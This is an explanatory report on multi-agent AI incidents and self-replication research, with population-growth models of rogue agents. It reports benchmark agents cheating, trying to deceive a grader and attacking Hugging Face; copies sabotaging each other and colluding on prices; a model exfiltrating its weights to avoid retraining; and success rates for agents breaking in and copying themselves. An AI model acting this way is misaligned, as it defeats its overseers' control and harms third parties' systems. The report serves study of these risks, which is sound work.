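In July 2026, agents' influence on one another did have consequences. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI to produce it.

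An estimated 30–40% of the benchmark's tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave notes for other agents in a shared software store. On 8 July one agent posted a request for help, and three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Around 95% of the attackers ran on a single internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

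A shared mistake drove much of this activity. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. They thought these answers were useless because they believed a grader would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained improperly. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive this grader. OpenAI was not using one, and the agents could have got perfect scores by submitting the answers. The belief came from a common source, the published paper about ExploitGym, but agents also passed it on to newcomers in their messages.

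Agents targeted Hugging Face to look for information about the grader. On 11 July, after one agent reported a way to get data out of the company's systems, participation among agents on the message board rose from about 20% to over 90%. METR concluded that the main motive was to understand how the grader worked, more than to steal answers. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 mentioned the grader, 89 mentioned solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. An AI system did this classification, and the investigators did not have time to check it closely.

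The agents spread aims as well as information. One agent became a coordinator and assigned work to hundreds of others, which often delegated parts of it further. Some agents with little time left ran experiments that might help the group, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own tasks. Another, which still had a large budget, hesitated to give up its own chance of success but agreed after others urged it to go ahead. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. The investigators describe one agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

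The message board also shows how hard it can be to tell influence from common cause. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox, which no other agent used. About five hours later, a second agent did the same, apparently without knowing about the first. The two agents were similar and had probably found the same solution to the same problem. The next day, another agent looked inside a mailbox and copied the idea. A list of mailboxes alone would not show which agents had copied the idea and which had thought of it independently.

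The agents sometimes corrected each other. When one wrongly predicted the next reset of their computers, others quickly showed that it was mistaken. They also interfered with each other by overwriting shared files and posting under the wrong names. Eventually, some began signing messages cryptographically.

This account has important limitations. The investigators had too much text to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse most of it. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had deliberately deceived them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that the report notes any removals important to its conclusions. The investigators did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report.

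### Whether one copy's misalignment predicts another's

An agent may behave badly because of its situation, without having any lasting harmful goal. Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that such misalignment can be highly correlated across copies. Once one copy misbehaves, others may follow because it influences them, or because the same feature of a shared environment affects them all. If this is right, evidence that a model has no lasting harmful goal would not rule out thousands of copies suddenly misbehaving. Anderson recommends that developers monitor agents with a different model, ideally from a different family.

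The Hugging Face attack gives this argument some support. Over 90% of the agents active on the message board joined in, and one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing so. But most agents found the board only because they were already looking for a way to cheat, and Anderson acknowledges that this may have made them easier to influence. The 1,200 agents that used the board were also a small fraction of those OpenAI had started, and their transcripts cannot show how the rest would have responded to the same messages. Measuring the influence would require comparing similar agents with and without access to the board.

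OpenAI believes its agents deferred to others partly because it had trained them to work as subagents, which take assignments from a coordinating agent. Models trained differently might not defer in this way. However, the UK's AI Security Institute found copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinating without permission across separate test runs, though Anderson considers that case less serious.

He also expects groups of rogue agents to have more ambitious goals than individual agents, because an agent with an ambitious goal has more reason to seek help. The evidence is mixed. The agents in the July attack went to extraordinary lengths, but their goal was still to pass a benchmark.

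### When copies cooperate and when they fight

Copies of one model can also work against each other. In an experiment by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, three copies were told to rewrite the same program within four hours, each in a different language. At first none knew about the others, and they soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work.

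The outcome depended strongly on the model. Across 120 runs per model, 98% of Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce, in which all three copies agreed on how to settle the dispute. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended when one copy locked the others out or did not end at all. Mythos 5 is more capable, but its copies were still often aggressive, locking out their rivals before making peace. In several runs they held a contest to decide which language was fastest, and the losers gave up their user's task.

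Identical copies can cooperate or fight. Having the same weights makes them respond similarly to a situation, but their instructions largely determine their aims. All the agents on the message board could benefit from the same discovery about the grader, and sharing it took little effort. In the rewriting experiment, only one language could win. A strong drive to finish the assigned task could produce cooperation in the first situation and sabotage in the second. However, the two cases involved different companies' models, so the difference in aims may not be the whole explanation.

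What the copies know about each other also seems to affect whether they cooperate. Many of the truces came after the copies recognised that their rivals were following conflicting instructions and were not hostile. But communication alone is not enough for cooperation. Anthropic also had copies play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both betray. The copies all betrayed at the same time even though they could talk to each other. When copies acted as competing sellers, they kept prices up even without a private channel by matching each other's public prices.

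Anthropic suspects that anticipating how others will react and knowing when to stop and ask a person help a model avoid such fights. Knowing when to ask matters even when copies get along, because the sellers cooperated at their customers' expense. To learn how a population will behave, an operator would therefore need to test the model in groups, with compatible and conflicting instructions, and check whether the agents ask for help as well as whether they agree.

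## What copying requires and how reliably agents do it

In the populations described so far, people chose how many agents to run, but self-replicating agents would add to that number themselves. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether agents can replicate themselves or complete parts of the process. Success rates have ranged from 0% to 90%, depending on the model and how much of the process it had to carry out itself.

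### What a new copy needs

A copy needs a place to run. An agent might rent a server, which requires payment and sometimes proof of identity, or take over someone else's computer. The copy also needs a model, the software around the model, and the agent's instructions and notes. To get the copy working, the agent must adapt the software to the new machine's hardware. After that, the copy must stay running through restarts, unpaid bills and attempts to remove it.

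Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used almost the same division in 2025 for *RepliBench*, a set of tests of whether agents can replicate. Their four areas are obtaining resources, getting model weights out of the developer's systems, replicating onto new computers and persisting there. Most tests tell the agent to make a copy, so they don't measure whether it would try to without being told.

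### Why the steps multiply

An attempt to copy fails if any step fails. Let pᵢ be the chance that step i succeeds when all the earlier steps have succeeded. For k steps,

chance of a working copy = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

An agent that has an 80% chance of succeeding at each of five steps has about a 33% chance of completing all five (0.8⁵). At 50% per step, that chance is 3%, and at 95% it is 77%. Moderate progress on every step can therefore turn an agent that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds. Progress on a single step matters much less unless that step is the weakest. Making one of the five 80% steps perfect raises the overall chance only to 41%.

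Multiplying an agent's scores from separate tests of each step does not always give its chance of completing them all. A separate test starts from a clean state, whereas an agent in the middle of an attempt has to deal with the results of its earlier choices, and its context (the text it can take into account at once) may be nearly full. On the other hand, an agent that has completed the first steps may be on an easy machine, in which case the remaining steps will probably go better than average.

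Retries also raise the success rate. If an agent has an 80% chance of passing each step on one try, two independent tries raise that to 96%, and the agent completes the five-step chain 82% of the time. Retries help less when the cause of failure persists. An agent that does not know how to start a model on unfamiliar hardware will probably not know on the second try either.

### Carrying a model or renting one

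If an agent takes its weights with it, they are usually by far the largest part of what it has to copy. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a Palisade Research study, used Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model of about 119 gigabytes. Copying it takes at least 16 minutes at one gigabit per second. To run it, the receiving machine needs two data-centre processors, which together cost $5–8 an hour to rent.

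*Personality self-replicators*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, describes an agent that copies the small files containing its instructions and memory, but not the model. The new copy sends its requests to a model hosted by a company.

| | Carries its weights | Copies only its files |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it moves | About 119 GB in Palisade's main tests | Instructions, notes and a small program |
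| What the new machine needs | Enough memory and processing power for the model | An internet connection |
| What it must keep obtaining | Computing power | Access to a hosted model |
| Who could stop many copies at once | No single company | The model's provider |

Copies that rent a model from a provider can use a better one than a cheap machine could run, but a provider that recognises their requests can close their accounts and stop them all together. Their survival is therefore almost perfectly correlated, unless they hold accounts with several providers. But no company can withdraw open weights that are already on a machine.

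The post also mentions Moltbunker, a project that claims to offer agents a network where they can run and copy themselves without a central operator. The author thinks it was probably a cryptocurrency scam, but that a working equivalent might plausibly appear within a year. The author predicts in a comment on *Personality self-replicators* that the two types will merge as open models improve and more agents run their own.

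### Early tests

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University tested whether agents could make running copies of themselves. An agent using the open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in 50% of trials, and one using Qwen 2.5 72B succeeded in 90%. The researchers concluded that AI had crossed a "red line", because several international statements on AI safety list self-replication among the few things AI systems should never do.

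Critics thought the test was too easy. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* also pointed to the small number of trials. According to a comment in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a LessWrong discussion of the study, the agent only had to copy a working installation to another folder on the same computer. It did not have to find a new machine, spread a large model over many processors or avoid detection. In the Fudan group's 2025 follow-up, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters succeeded 70% of the time, but it too had direct access to the place where the copy would run.

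*RepliBench* tested the steps separately with 86 tasks in 20 groups, using simulated versions of services such as payment processors and cloud providers where possible. The five leading models in the study did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to replicate onto it. In the best-known result, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups. But that score counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, so an agent could reach 50% by succeeding in only about 7% of attempts, assuming the attempts are independent.

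AISI therefore concludes that a model probably cannot replicate unless it can do all the component tasks, and that even a model that can do them all may fail to put them together.

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined agents' inclination to replicate by giving 21 of them access to a Kubernetes cluster, a group of computers managed by software that starts and stops copies of programs. According to Air and colleagues' summary, more than half tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure. Because starting copies is routine on such a cluster and the agents already had access, the result is better evidence that agents may make too many copies than that they could escape.

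### Breaking in and copying in one run

As far as Palisade knew, its May 2026 study was the first to combine a break-in with a complete copy. Researchers put an agent on one machine and a web application with a deliberate weakness on another. A single prompt told the agent to break in and install a working model with its software. A run succeeded if the installed model answered requests, even if it could not make another copy.

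Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of the runs it did not refuse. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%.

| Runs that reached each step | Opus 4 (May 2025) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did not refuse | 36 | 37 | 36 |
| Gained full control of the target | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| Found the model files | 35 | 37 | 35 |
| Copied the weights | 8 | 32 | 35 |
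| Started the model | 4 | 26 | 34 |
| Got answers from the model | 2 | 6 | 29 |

All three models almost always broke in. Opus 4 usually failed to transfer the weights, while Opus 4.5 transferred them but rarely got the new model to answer. GPT models improved too, from 0% for GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.4.

Claude and GPT could not transfer their own weights, so the new agents they installed ran on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The 81% figure therefore applies only to the first generation, since the next would run on Qwen. When Qwen3.5-122B-A10B did the whole job itself, it succeeded in 9 of 47 runs, or 19%. Its weakest step was handing over to a helper agent that was supposed to do the copying. The helper started in only 15 of the 30 runs that gained full control of the target. A smaller and newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs on a single processor, though with so few runs luck could explain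 the difference.

These percentages also exclude refused runs. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of its 82 runs and completed about 15% of the total. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B completed 7% of all its runs. Refusals depended on how the prompt described the task, and Air and colleagues note that further training can remove them altogether from an open-weight model. A deliberate attacker would therefore get the higher completion rates, which exclude refusals.

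The researchers started new runs from successful ones to test whether copies could continue the chain. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9% of second-generation runs and 6% of third-generation runs, again without refusals. Each generation faced a different target, so the decline may be due more to harder targets than to damaged copies. At these rates, a lineage with one try per generation would complete all three steps about once in 900 attempts.

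The researchers also started Qwen3.6-27B once on a rented machine in Canada, and it spread without further human help to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy broke into the next machine, installed the weights and passed on the original prompt. The researchers had prepared all the targets and arranged for each copy to find the next target. This shows that such copying is possible, but a single success does not establish how often it would work.

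### A worm on a test network

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes one that uses a language model to choose its actions. The researchers released it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines that included servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. On average, the worm gained high-level control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. Its longest lineage reached seven generations.

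It therefore copied itself to about 88% of the machines it controlled, far more than the open-weight models did in Palisade's tests. One likely reason is that it installed a model only on machines with a suitable graphics processor, and copies on weaker machines sent their queries to those. The copies on weaker machines resemble file-only replicators, except that they depend on a stolen machine instead of a company. Defenders who disconnected that machine would also disable the copies that depended on it, unless those copies could reach another machine with a model. Guan and colleagues also built more elaborate software around their model, which gave it relevant information at each stage and recorded what it had found.

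The researchers planted a weakness in every machine on the network, although they chose common ones. They also left out features that would have helped the worm hide. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) considers the experiment better evidence of such a worm's ability to adapt than of its ability to spread unnoticed. Dividing a network into separate parts, isolating infected machines and fixing known weaknesses would still block the worm's routes.

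### Television boxes and smart ovens

The need for data-centre processors limits where a weight-carrying agent can go. In October 2026, the Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman tested whether cheap household devices would be enough (*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*). They had a 9-billion-parameter model try to get a language model running on nine types of hardware, and it succeeded on eight. The result matters because an ordinary worm works only on the devices its programmer prepared for.

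La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) reports that the researchers also ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android television boxes costing about $55 each. Each box held two layers of the model. Together they produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, so a reply of 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes. An agent that needed 100,000 tokens to make one copy would take about three days, which fits the researchers' statement that such a population might double only every few days. Splitting a model also adds points of failure. If each of the 15 boxes were online 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 would be online together only 86% of the time.

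The researchers tested spreading separately, on a simulated network of eight Android devices. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, reached all eight in four of five tries, and no other open model they tested managed it. The researchers had made the devices trivial to break into, so they call the result an upper bound on real-world success. Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them, and the models that could complete the process were still too large to run on such devices.

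Agents might also improve without a better model if each one passed on notes about what had worked. Notes about one kind of device may be useless on another, so it is unclear how much they would help on an unfamiliar network. A mistaken note could also mislead every later generation. Because copies would inherit the notes, selection could act on them.

Zhou and Freeman predict that small models will match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and that small replicators carrying their own weights may become possible soon afterwards. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, which carries a Reuters report, makes the stronger forecast that small models could replicate autonomously by the end of the year. The original prediction is about performance in simplified tests, and it assumes that progress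 on the separate steps will continue and that small models will learn to combine them. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* adds that Anthropic has not demonstrated a rogue system spreading across real household devices. Zhou and Freeman's study appears to be the most recent published test of replication.

### Objections and replies

The targets in these experiments were much easier than most real ones. Air and colleagues acknowledge that theirs had no defences and exposed login details in ways real applications rarely do. They argue that other research is already improving AI's ability to break into computers, and that their main contribution concerns the copying that follows. This is a fair defence of the copying results, but the overall success rate still depends on the break-in. If better defences reduced Opus 4.6's chance of gaining control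 from 97% to 1%, and nothing else changed, its overall success rate would fall from 81% to below 1%.

Palisade's agents also did not have to search for a target. Few machines on the internet have suitable processors, and Palisade's researchers think that finding ones an agent can reach and break into is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. Zhou and Freeman's work on household devices would remove part of this obstacle, but the copies would be much slower.

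Large file transfers might reveal an agent that is copying itself. Watkins, a security expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, considers it infeasible for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to replicate, because of the resources it would need. Moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would also probably attract attention. Air and colleagues reply that such transfers are routine wherever people work with AI models, and that each copy took 30–60 minutes to make, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. But that median covers intrusions of all kinds, and a sudden transfer of 119 gigabytes may be easier to notice than most. These objections are weaker for small models and hardly apply to agents that copy only their files.

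The agents in these tests were explicitly told to copy themselves. A criminal could give the same instructions, so the results bear directly on deliberate misuse, but they are much weaker evidence that an agent would copy itself on its own initiative. AISI has reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even though agents' success rate on its tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. In a 2024 study that Air and colleagues cite, Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its weights in 35–80% of trials after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% without that training. Air and colleagues expect agents' inclination to copy themselves to grow as companies train them for longer tasks, because an agent that someone shuts down cannot finish its task. This prediction is theoretical, and their experiments do not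 test it.

No AI population has yet been confirmed to sustain itself outside a laboratory. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, writes that agents have already broken into other systems and out of their test environments, as in the Hugging Face attack, but that full escape remains hypothetical. Ordinary malware has spread on a large scale for years. The Kimwolf botnet, a criminally controlled network, infected more than two million devices, most of them Android television boxes. This supports Anthropic's choice of device, but also the claim in Bonifacic (2026), *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, that the threat is less novel than it seems. The LessWrong critic of the Fudan study similarly argued that a simple virus would count as self-replicating AI even if it merely carried a language model. On this view, the model matters only if it makes the virus spread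 better or does serious harm itself.

Staying active may be harder than making the first copy. Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian article relaying TechCrunch's reporting, lists lasting access to servers, payment and identity checks as the remaining barriers. Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TechCrunch that unauthorised copying may be more likely in a place already set up to run powerful models. An AI company's own servers are such a place, and an agent there would not have to rent a machine or move its weights across the internet. Yet the ability to replicate no longer delays releases under OpenAI's safety framework, and in 2026 Anthropic removed it from the thresholds that trigger its stricter safeguards.

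## When a self-replicating population grows, dies out or levels off

A population of self-copying agents grows only while new agents appear faster than old ones disappear. Agents disappear when owners remove them from their machines, providers close accounts or software crashes, so an agent that can copy itself may not produce a lasting population.

The reproduction number R is the mean number of working successors an agent leaves before it stops. It differs from the success rate of a single copying attempt, because an agent may try more than once. If an agent makes m attempts on average and each has a chance p of working,

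R = m × p

In Palisade's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of the runs it did not refuse, so two attempts per agent would bring R to about 1.6. An agent with the 6% success rate of the third generation of Qwen copies would need 17 attempts to bring R just above 1. Air and colleagues, who ran these tests, did not measure how many attempts an agent could make before someone stopped it. *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, infected devices must infect enough further machines for growth to continue, which in effect means R has to exceed 1.

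### Why most small lineages die out

The standard model of a young population is the branching process, which Francis Galton and Henry Watson used in the 1870s to study how surnames disappear. In this model, each agent independently produces a random number of successors, with mean R, and then stops.

After n generations, one founder has Rⁿ living descendants on average. If R is 0.8, the average is about 0.1 after ten generations and about 0.00001 after fifty. The chance that any descendant is left cannot exceed the average number left, so it also falls toward zero and the lineage eventually dies out.

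A lineage also dies out when R is exactly 1, unless every agent leaves exactly one successor. The average lineage size stays at one, but chance moves the actual size up and down, and a lineage that reaches zero cannot recover. Extinction may take a long time. If the number of successors per agent follows a Poisson distribution, about 2% of lineages last 100 generations, and those that do have about 50 members on average at that point.

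When R is above 1, a lineage may survive, but luck can still end it early. Let q be the chance that a founder's lineage eventually dies out. If the founder has j successors, all j of their lineages must die out too, which happens with probability q^j. Averaging over the possible values of j gives

q = p₀ + p₁q + p₂q² + p₃q³ + …

where pⱼ is the chance that an agent leaves exactly j successors. The equation always has the solution q = 1. When R is above 1 it also has a smaller one, which is the true chance of extinction.

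The Poisson distribution applies when an agent makes many attempts that each have a small, independent chance of working. The equation then becomes q = e^(−R(1−q)). For R = 1.2 the solution is about 0.69, so one founder's lineage survives about 31% of the time. A lineage is most likely to die out early. About 30% of founders leave no successor, but once ten agents are running, the chance that all their lineages die out is about 2%.

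### When a few agents leave most of the successors

Agents may differ widely in how many successors they leave. One that breaks into a company with many suitable processors might start dozens of copies, while one on a slow household device starts none. Epidemiologists call this pattern superspreading and often model it with a negative binomial distribution with mean R and dispersion parameter k. The variance is R + R²/k, so for a given R, a smaller k means that fewer agents leave most of the successors.

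| Mean of 1.2 successors per agent | Poisson | Negative binomial, k = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance | 1.2 | 15.6 |
| Agents that leave no successors | 30% | 77% |
| Agents that leave ten or more | almost none | 3.6% |
| Chance that one founder's lineage survives | 31% | 3% |
| Chance that at least one of 100 lineages survives | almost 100% | 96% |

In the right-hand column, the 3.6% of agents with ten or more successors produce just over half of all successors. A lineage usually ends before it produces one of these agents. Surviving lineages are on average about ten times as large as those in the Poisson case, because the average size across all lineages is the same in both cases but far fewer lineages survive.

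Lloyd-Smith and colleagues (2005) found this pattern in human diseases in *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence*. They estimated k at about 0.16 for SARS and concluded that strong variation makes outbreaks rarer but more explosive. Nobody has published an estimate of k for AI agents, so k = 0.1 is only an illustration.

For a small advantage s = R − 1, the chance of survival is approximately

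2s / σ²

where σ² is the variance of the number of successors. At R = 1.2 this gives 33% in the Poisson case and 2.6% in the other, which is close to the exact answers even though 0.2 is not very small. Doubling the variance halves a founder's chances even if R stays the same.

Each founder's lineage has a low chance of survival, but with 100 founders the chance that at least one lineage survives is 96%, as the table shows. That figure is correct only if the founders' chances are independent. If all 100 exploit the same weakness, one patch could end every lineage, and the chance that at least one survives would be lower.

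### A steady supply of new founders

A population in which R is below 1 can persist if new founders keep arriving. They might be agents that criminals release or agents that escape from an operator's control. Mathematicians call this a branching process with immigration. If a new founders arrive in each generation, then

expected number next generation = R × expected number now + a

and the expected number settles at a / (1 − R). With R = 0.8 and one new founder per generation, it settles at 5. The newest founder counts as 1, the previous founder's lineage has 0.8 members left on average, the one before that 0.64, and so on, which adds up to 5.

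The population varies around this average, with a standard deviation of about 3.3 if the number of successors per agent follows a Poisson distribution. With k = 0.1, the standard deviation is 10, so the population would usually be very small but would occasionally have dozens of members. The average is also sensitive to R when R is close to 1. It doubles to 10 if R rises from 0.8 to 0.9, and doubles again to 20 at 0.95.

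If the supply of founders rises without limit, so does the population, even though every lineage is dying out. For example, if R stays at 0.8 but the number of new founders grows by 10% per generation, the population also grows by 10% per generation and stays at about 3.7 times the number of founders that have just arrived. A rising count of unauthorised agents would therefore not prove that R is above 1. To determine that, investigators would have to find out which agents started which. Stopping new releases would end this population but would not end one that sustains itself.

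### A limited pool of machines

No population can grow forever, because it runs out of machines. Models of epidemics and computer worms describe this with an equation such as

dN/dt = bN(1 − N/K) − μN

N is the number of running agents, and K is the number that the vulnerable machines could hold. The copying rate b is the number of successors each agent produces per day when almost all of those machines are free. The removal rate μ is the fraction of agents that stop each day. The factor (1 − N/K) is the share of vulnerable machines still free. Copying slows as this share falls, because agents that pick targets at random waste more attempts on machines that already run an agent.

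A small population grows at a rate of b − μ. It stops growing when b(1 − N/K) equals μ, at a population of K(1 − μ/b). The average agent lasts 1/μ days, so R starts at b/μ in this model. The table uses K = 100,000 and b = 0.35 per day.

| Removal rate μ per day | R at the start | Early growth | Final number of agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 3.5 | doubles every 2.8 days | about 71,000 |
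| 0.2 | 1.75 | doubles every 4.6 days | about 43,000 |
| 0.3 | 1.17 | doubles every 14 days | about 14,000 |
| 0.35 | 1 | none | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.88 | halves every 14 days | 0 |

In the first row, a population that starts with one agent takes about 45 days to reach half its final size. Growth looks slow for most of that time, with only about 150 agents after 20 days.

The branching process accounts for the chance that a single founder's lineage dies out by luck, which the equation leaves out because it treats N as a smooth quantity. If each agent has the same daily chances of copying itself and of stopping, a founder's lineage survives with probability 1 − μ/b, or 71% in the first row.

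The equation also assumes that a cleaned machine immediately becomes vulnerable again, and that agents affect one another only by using up machines. Cooperating agents would break the second assumption, because their growth rate might rise with their number.

### The Slammer worm

Slammer, a worm that spread through a flaw in Microsoft database software on 25 January 2003, is a good test of this kind of model. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) reconstructed its spread in *Inside the Slammer Worm*. At first, the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds. The worm infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes.

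The equation correctly predicts that Slammer would grow exponentially at first and then slow as vulnerable machines ran out, but it underestimates how long the spread took. With K = 75,000, a doubling time of 8.5 seconds and almost no removal, it predicts that a worm starting on one machine would reach 90% of the pool in under three minutes. Slammer took longer because its own traffic had clogged the networks after about three minutes, so each copy could reach fewer new machines per second, which means b fell as N rose.

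Slammer fitted in a single packet of data and infected a machine as soon as that packet arrived. An agent that carries the 119-gigabyte model from Palisade's main tests has to move about 300 million times as much data and then get the model running. Congestion could therefore affect AI replicators when there are far fewer of them, at least where many share a connection.

Microsoft had released a patch six months before the attack, but many owners had not installed it. Restarting an infected machine removed the worm, which existed only in memory, but an unpatched machine could quickly be infected again.

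### Patching and shutdown as races against growth

Restarting machines raises μ, whereas patching them removes them from the pool. If defenders patch a fraction f of the machines, agents waste that fraction of their attempts, and the early growth rate falls to b(1 − f) − μ. The population dies out once f reaches 1 − μ/b. With b = 0.35 and μ = 0.1, defenders would have to patch 71% of the machines. If they also doubled the removal rate to 0.2, patching 43% would be enough.

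Defenders could eliminate such a population without finding all the copies at once. If they kept removing agents faster than new ones appeared, the population would eventually die out. Air and colleagues write that containment would require disabling every copy, which is true if the remaining copies could start multiplying again after defenders stopped looking.

The longer defenders take to respond to a growing population, the more copies they have to remove. With b = 0.35 and μ = 0.1, a small population grows about twelvefold in ten days, the median time that companies take to detect an intrusion. If defenders then raised μ to 0.45, the population would take 25 days to shrink back to its original size.

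The clean-up of Mirai, a botnet of routers and cameras, gives some idea of a realistic removal rate. According to NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*, Anthropic's researchers point out that quarantining infected homes cleared 92% of infections in 14 days, compared with 74% when nobody notified the customers. If machines leave at a constant rate, μ is about 0.18 per day with quarantine and 0.10 without notification. In the example above, quarantine would lower the final population from about 72,000 agents to 48,000 and lengthen the doubling time from 2.7 days to 4.1, but the population wouldn't die out.

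These rates come from ordinary malware. An AI agent might be harder to remove, because it could hide or reinstall itself after a clean-up, or it might be easier to notice. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes a trade-off between stealth and speed, since sending a model of several gigabytes to each new device leaves obvious traces. If copying at full speed doubled b from 0.35 to 0.7 but raised μ from 0.1 to 0.5, because providers noticed the traffic, the growth rate would fall from 0.25 to 0.2. In that case, the population would grow faster if the agents copied themselves at the lower rate.

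### Palisade's simulation of 13,000 copies

Palisade built a public simulator to extrapolate from its experiments. According to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, the simulator uses the measured copying times and success rates and assumes an unlimited supply of targets. In the simulation, Opus produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours, so the population doubled about every 53 minutes. Palisade describes this result as an upper limit.

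A much simpler calculation gives almost the same number. Suppose every agent spends 45 minutes on each attempt, within the 30–60 minutes that Air and colleagues report, and never stops. Twelve hours allows 16 rounds of attempts. At an 81% success rate, the population grows by a factor of 1.81 each round and reaches about 13,300. The table shows the results of the same calculation for the success rates of other models in Palisade's tests.

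| Success rate per attempt | Agents after 12 hours | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 81% (Opus 4.6) | 13,300 | 53 minutes |
| 33% (Qwen3.6-27B) | 96 | 1.8 hours |
| 19% (Qwen3.5-122B-A10B) | 16 | 3 hours |
| 6% (Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, third generation) | 2.5 | 9 hours |

The first row applies only if every copy is as capable as Opus, but the copies Opus installed ran on a Qwen model and would have spread at one of the lower rates. The simulation is therefore better read as showing what might happen if someone stole a model like Opus, or if open-weight models caught up with it.

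The assumption of unlimited targets is even less realistic. At the same rate, the population would reach about 170 million after 24 hours and two trillion after 36, which is more than the number of computers in the world. If only 1,000 reachable servers had both a suitable processor and a weakness the agents could exploit, agents would occupy half of them in under nine hours, and the population could never reach 13,000.

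The evidence is strongest for the copying time, at least for easy targets. In Palisade's run across four countries, each hop took about 50 minutes on average, according to The Decoder. That figure excludes the time needed to find targets. If finding one took a day, the population would double at most about once a day, however fast the copying was.

Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, expects much less alarming results on a company network with even moderate monitoring. He may well be right, but if monitoring failed and the population doubled every 53 minutes, as in the simulation, defenders would have to stop the average agent within about 76 minutes of its start to prevent growth.

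### Anthropic's doubling time of days

Zhou and Freeman expect a population on household devices to double in days. This is consistent with Palisade's figure because Palisade's agents used data-centre processors. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* gives the underlying estimates. A 9-billion-parameter model would need about 28–51 hours to get a language model running on a new host, and a 26-billion-parameter model about 71–150 hours.

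If every attempt succeeded and agents never stopped, the population would double in the time it takes to set up one copy, which is about 1–2 days for the smaller model (b = 0.33–0.59 per day) and 3–6 days for the larger (b = 0.11–0.23 per day). With Mirai's removal rates, the smaller model's population would grow with or without quarantine. The larger model's population, at 150 hours per copy, would barely grow without quarantine and would die out with it.

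These estimates do not include the time needed to find a device and break into it, and neither model completed the whole process. GLM-5.2 did complete it, but it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each device. Nobody has shown that these smaller models could spread to more devices, so the experiment doesn't provide a value of R for a population that runs on such devices.

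Splitting a model across 15 boxes, as the researchers did with the larger one, also raises the removal rate. If owners cleaned each box independently at Mirai's slower rate, a group of 15 would lose its first box after about 17 hours on average, long before it could finish a copy. Such an agent would need spare boxes or a quick way to replace lost ones. Ordinary code might replace them, which would make the agent partly a conventional botnet.

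Estimates of the Kimwolf botnet's size range from about 1.8 million devices (Cybernews, *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*) to about two million. At 15 devices per agent, a botnet of that size could hold 120,000 to 133,000 agents. The devices' combined computing power would equal only about 40 H100s, a type of data-centre processor.

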